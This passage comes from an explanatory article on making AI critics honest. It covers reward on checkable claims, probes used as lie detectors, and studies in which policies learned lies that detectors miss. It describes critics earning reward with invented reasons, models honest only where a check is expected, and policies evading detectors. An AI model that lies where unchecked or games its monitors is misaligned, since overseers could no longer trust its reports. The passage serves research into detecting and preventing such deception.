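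Bai and colleagues also used the critics to reward a policy that proposed ideas. They sampled 16 predictions for each idea and ran the program only if more than three differed from the majority. They therefore tested 36.3% of ideas, which allowed 2.75 times as many policy updates for the same number of tests. On the benchmark, the rule selected about 70% of the critic's errors for testing. It missed the other 30% because the critic made those errors consistently across samples.

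Reinforcement learning rewarded these critics only for their predictions, so, like DeepSeek's first verifier, they could earn full reward for a correct verdict with an invented reason. Some of the critiques they had learned from may also have given invented reasons for correct verdicts. For about 24% of those critiques, Gemini had repeatedly failed to predict the outcome, so the researchers told it the outcome and had it write reasoning to match.

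The form of the reasoning affected accuracy, though. During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a critic with no constraints on its reasoning fell from 54.6% to 40.3%, and the critic developed superficial shortcuts. A critic that had to compare the two programs on a fixed list of criteria improved from 55.6% to 60.7%.

New tasks also differ from uncheckable claims, because the researchers could still run every program. A critic that is honest everywhere and one that is honest only where it expects a check earn the same reward on checkable claims, so that reward cannot favour either. Which critic training produces depends on the starting model's habits and on whether it can recognise claims that nobody will check. If developers also reward uncheckable claims for being convincing, the selectively honest critic earns more.

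Bottman and Oblomkov provide some evidence that honest habits can outlast the incentive that produced them. They trained a model on problems in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from rules, and gave it a large reward for proofs, then reduced the reward. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When they trained the same model with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 training steps. However, the model could still get some reward for a proof after the reduction, so the experiment did not test claims that nobody can prove.

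A more direct test would be to train a critic on claims that are easy to check, then ask it about claims that appear uncheckable but that experts have already established as true or false. The researchers would have to keep the expert answers out of the reward, or they would be training the critic on the test claims.

### Signals from inside the model

A lie detector for a language model examines the model's internal numerical activity instead of its words. It is usually a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples of honest and deceptive output. If a critic's internal activity is different when it invents a flaw, the probe can tell invented flaws from real ones even when they look identical to the evaluator. Another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments offers some hope for this approach. The model stopped reporting the truth, but a probe fitted before training could still read it from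 the model's activity.

Probes are less useful against honest mistakes. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), they detect the intent to deceive more than any particular false content. A probe would therefore miss a false claim from a critic that sincerely misread a program.

The suspicious critic in the earlier example made 240 true objections and 420 false ones. Suppose it knowingly invented 300 of the false ones and believed the other 120. A detector that flags 90% of the inventions and 3% of everything else would leave about 233 true objections and 146 false ones. The probability that an unflagged objection is true would be 61%, up from 36%. If all 420 false objections were honest mistakes, that probability would stay at 36%.

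A model trained with a detector may also learn to evade it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on policies instead of critics. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicted the information. They trained a detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores imitate a cheap reviewer who prefers the lies and an expert who sees only the answers that the detector flags.

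If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. Lying should then earn a higher average reward than honesty only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. With GRPO, however, over 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 75%. The policy had learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed.

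Policies did not always learn to evade the detector. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of one policy's answers were deceptive. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept policies honest, which makes sense because that model was already fairly honest. Policies that learned from a fixed set of answers, without trying out their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates because they had less opportunity to discover which lies would work.

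*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to much larger models. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers containing an undetected lie fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. Rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well as sending it to an expert, so experts were needed only to label examples for the detector.

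The detectors were less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, it still caught most lies but raised many more false alarms. For the Qwen models, it flagged over 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. A critic trained against such a detector could lose reward for many genuine claims.

In both studies, the background information showed which answers were lies. Developers have no such labels for uncheckable flaw claims, so they would have to train a detector on critics that invent checkable flaws or are instructed to lie. That detector might not recognise the inventions of a critic that learned to make them through reward. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to watch for evasion, but developers would have the same difficulty checking whether that detector works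 on uncheckable claims.
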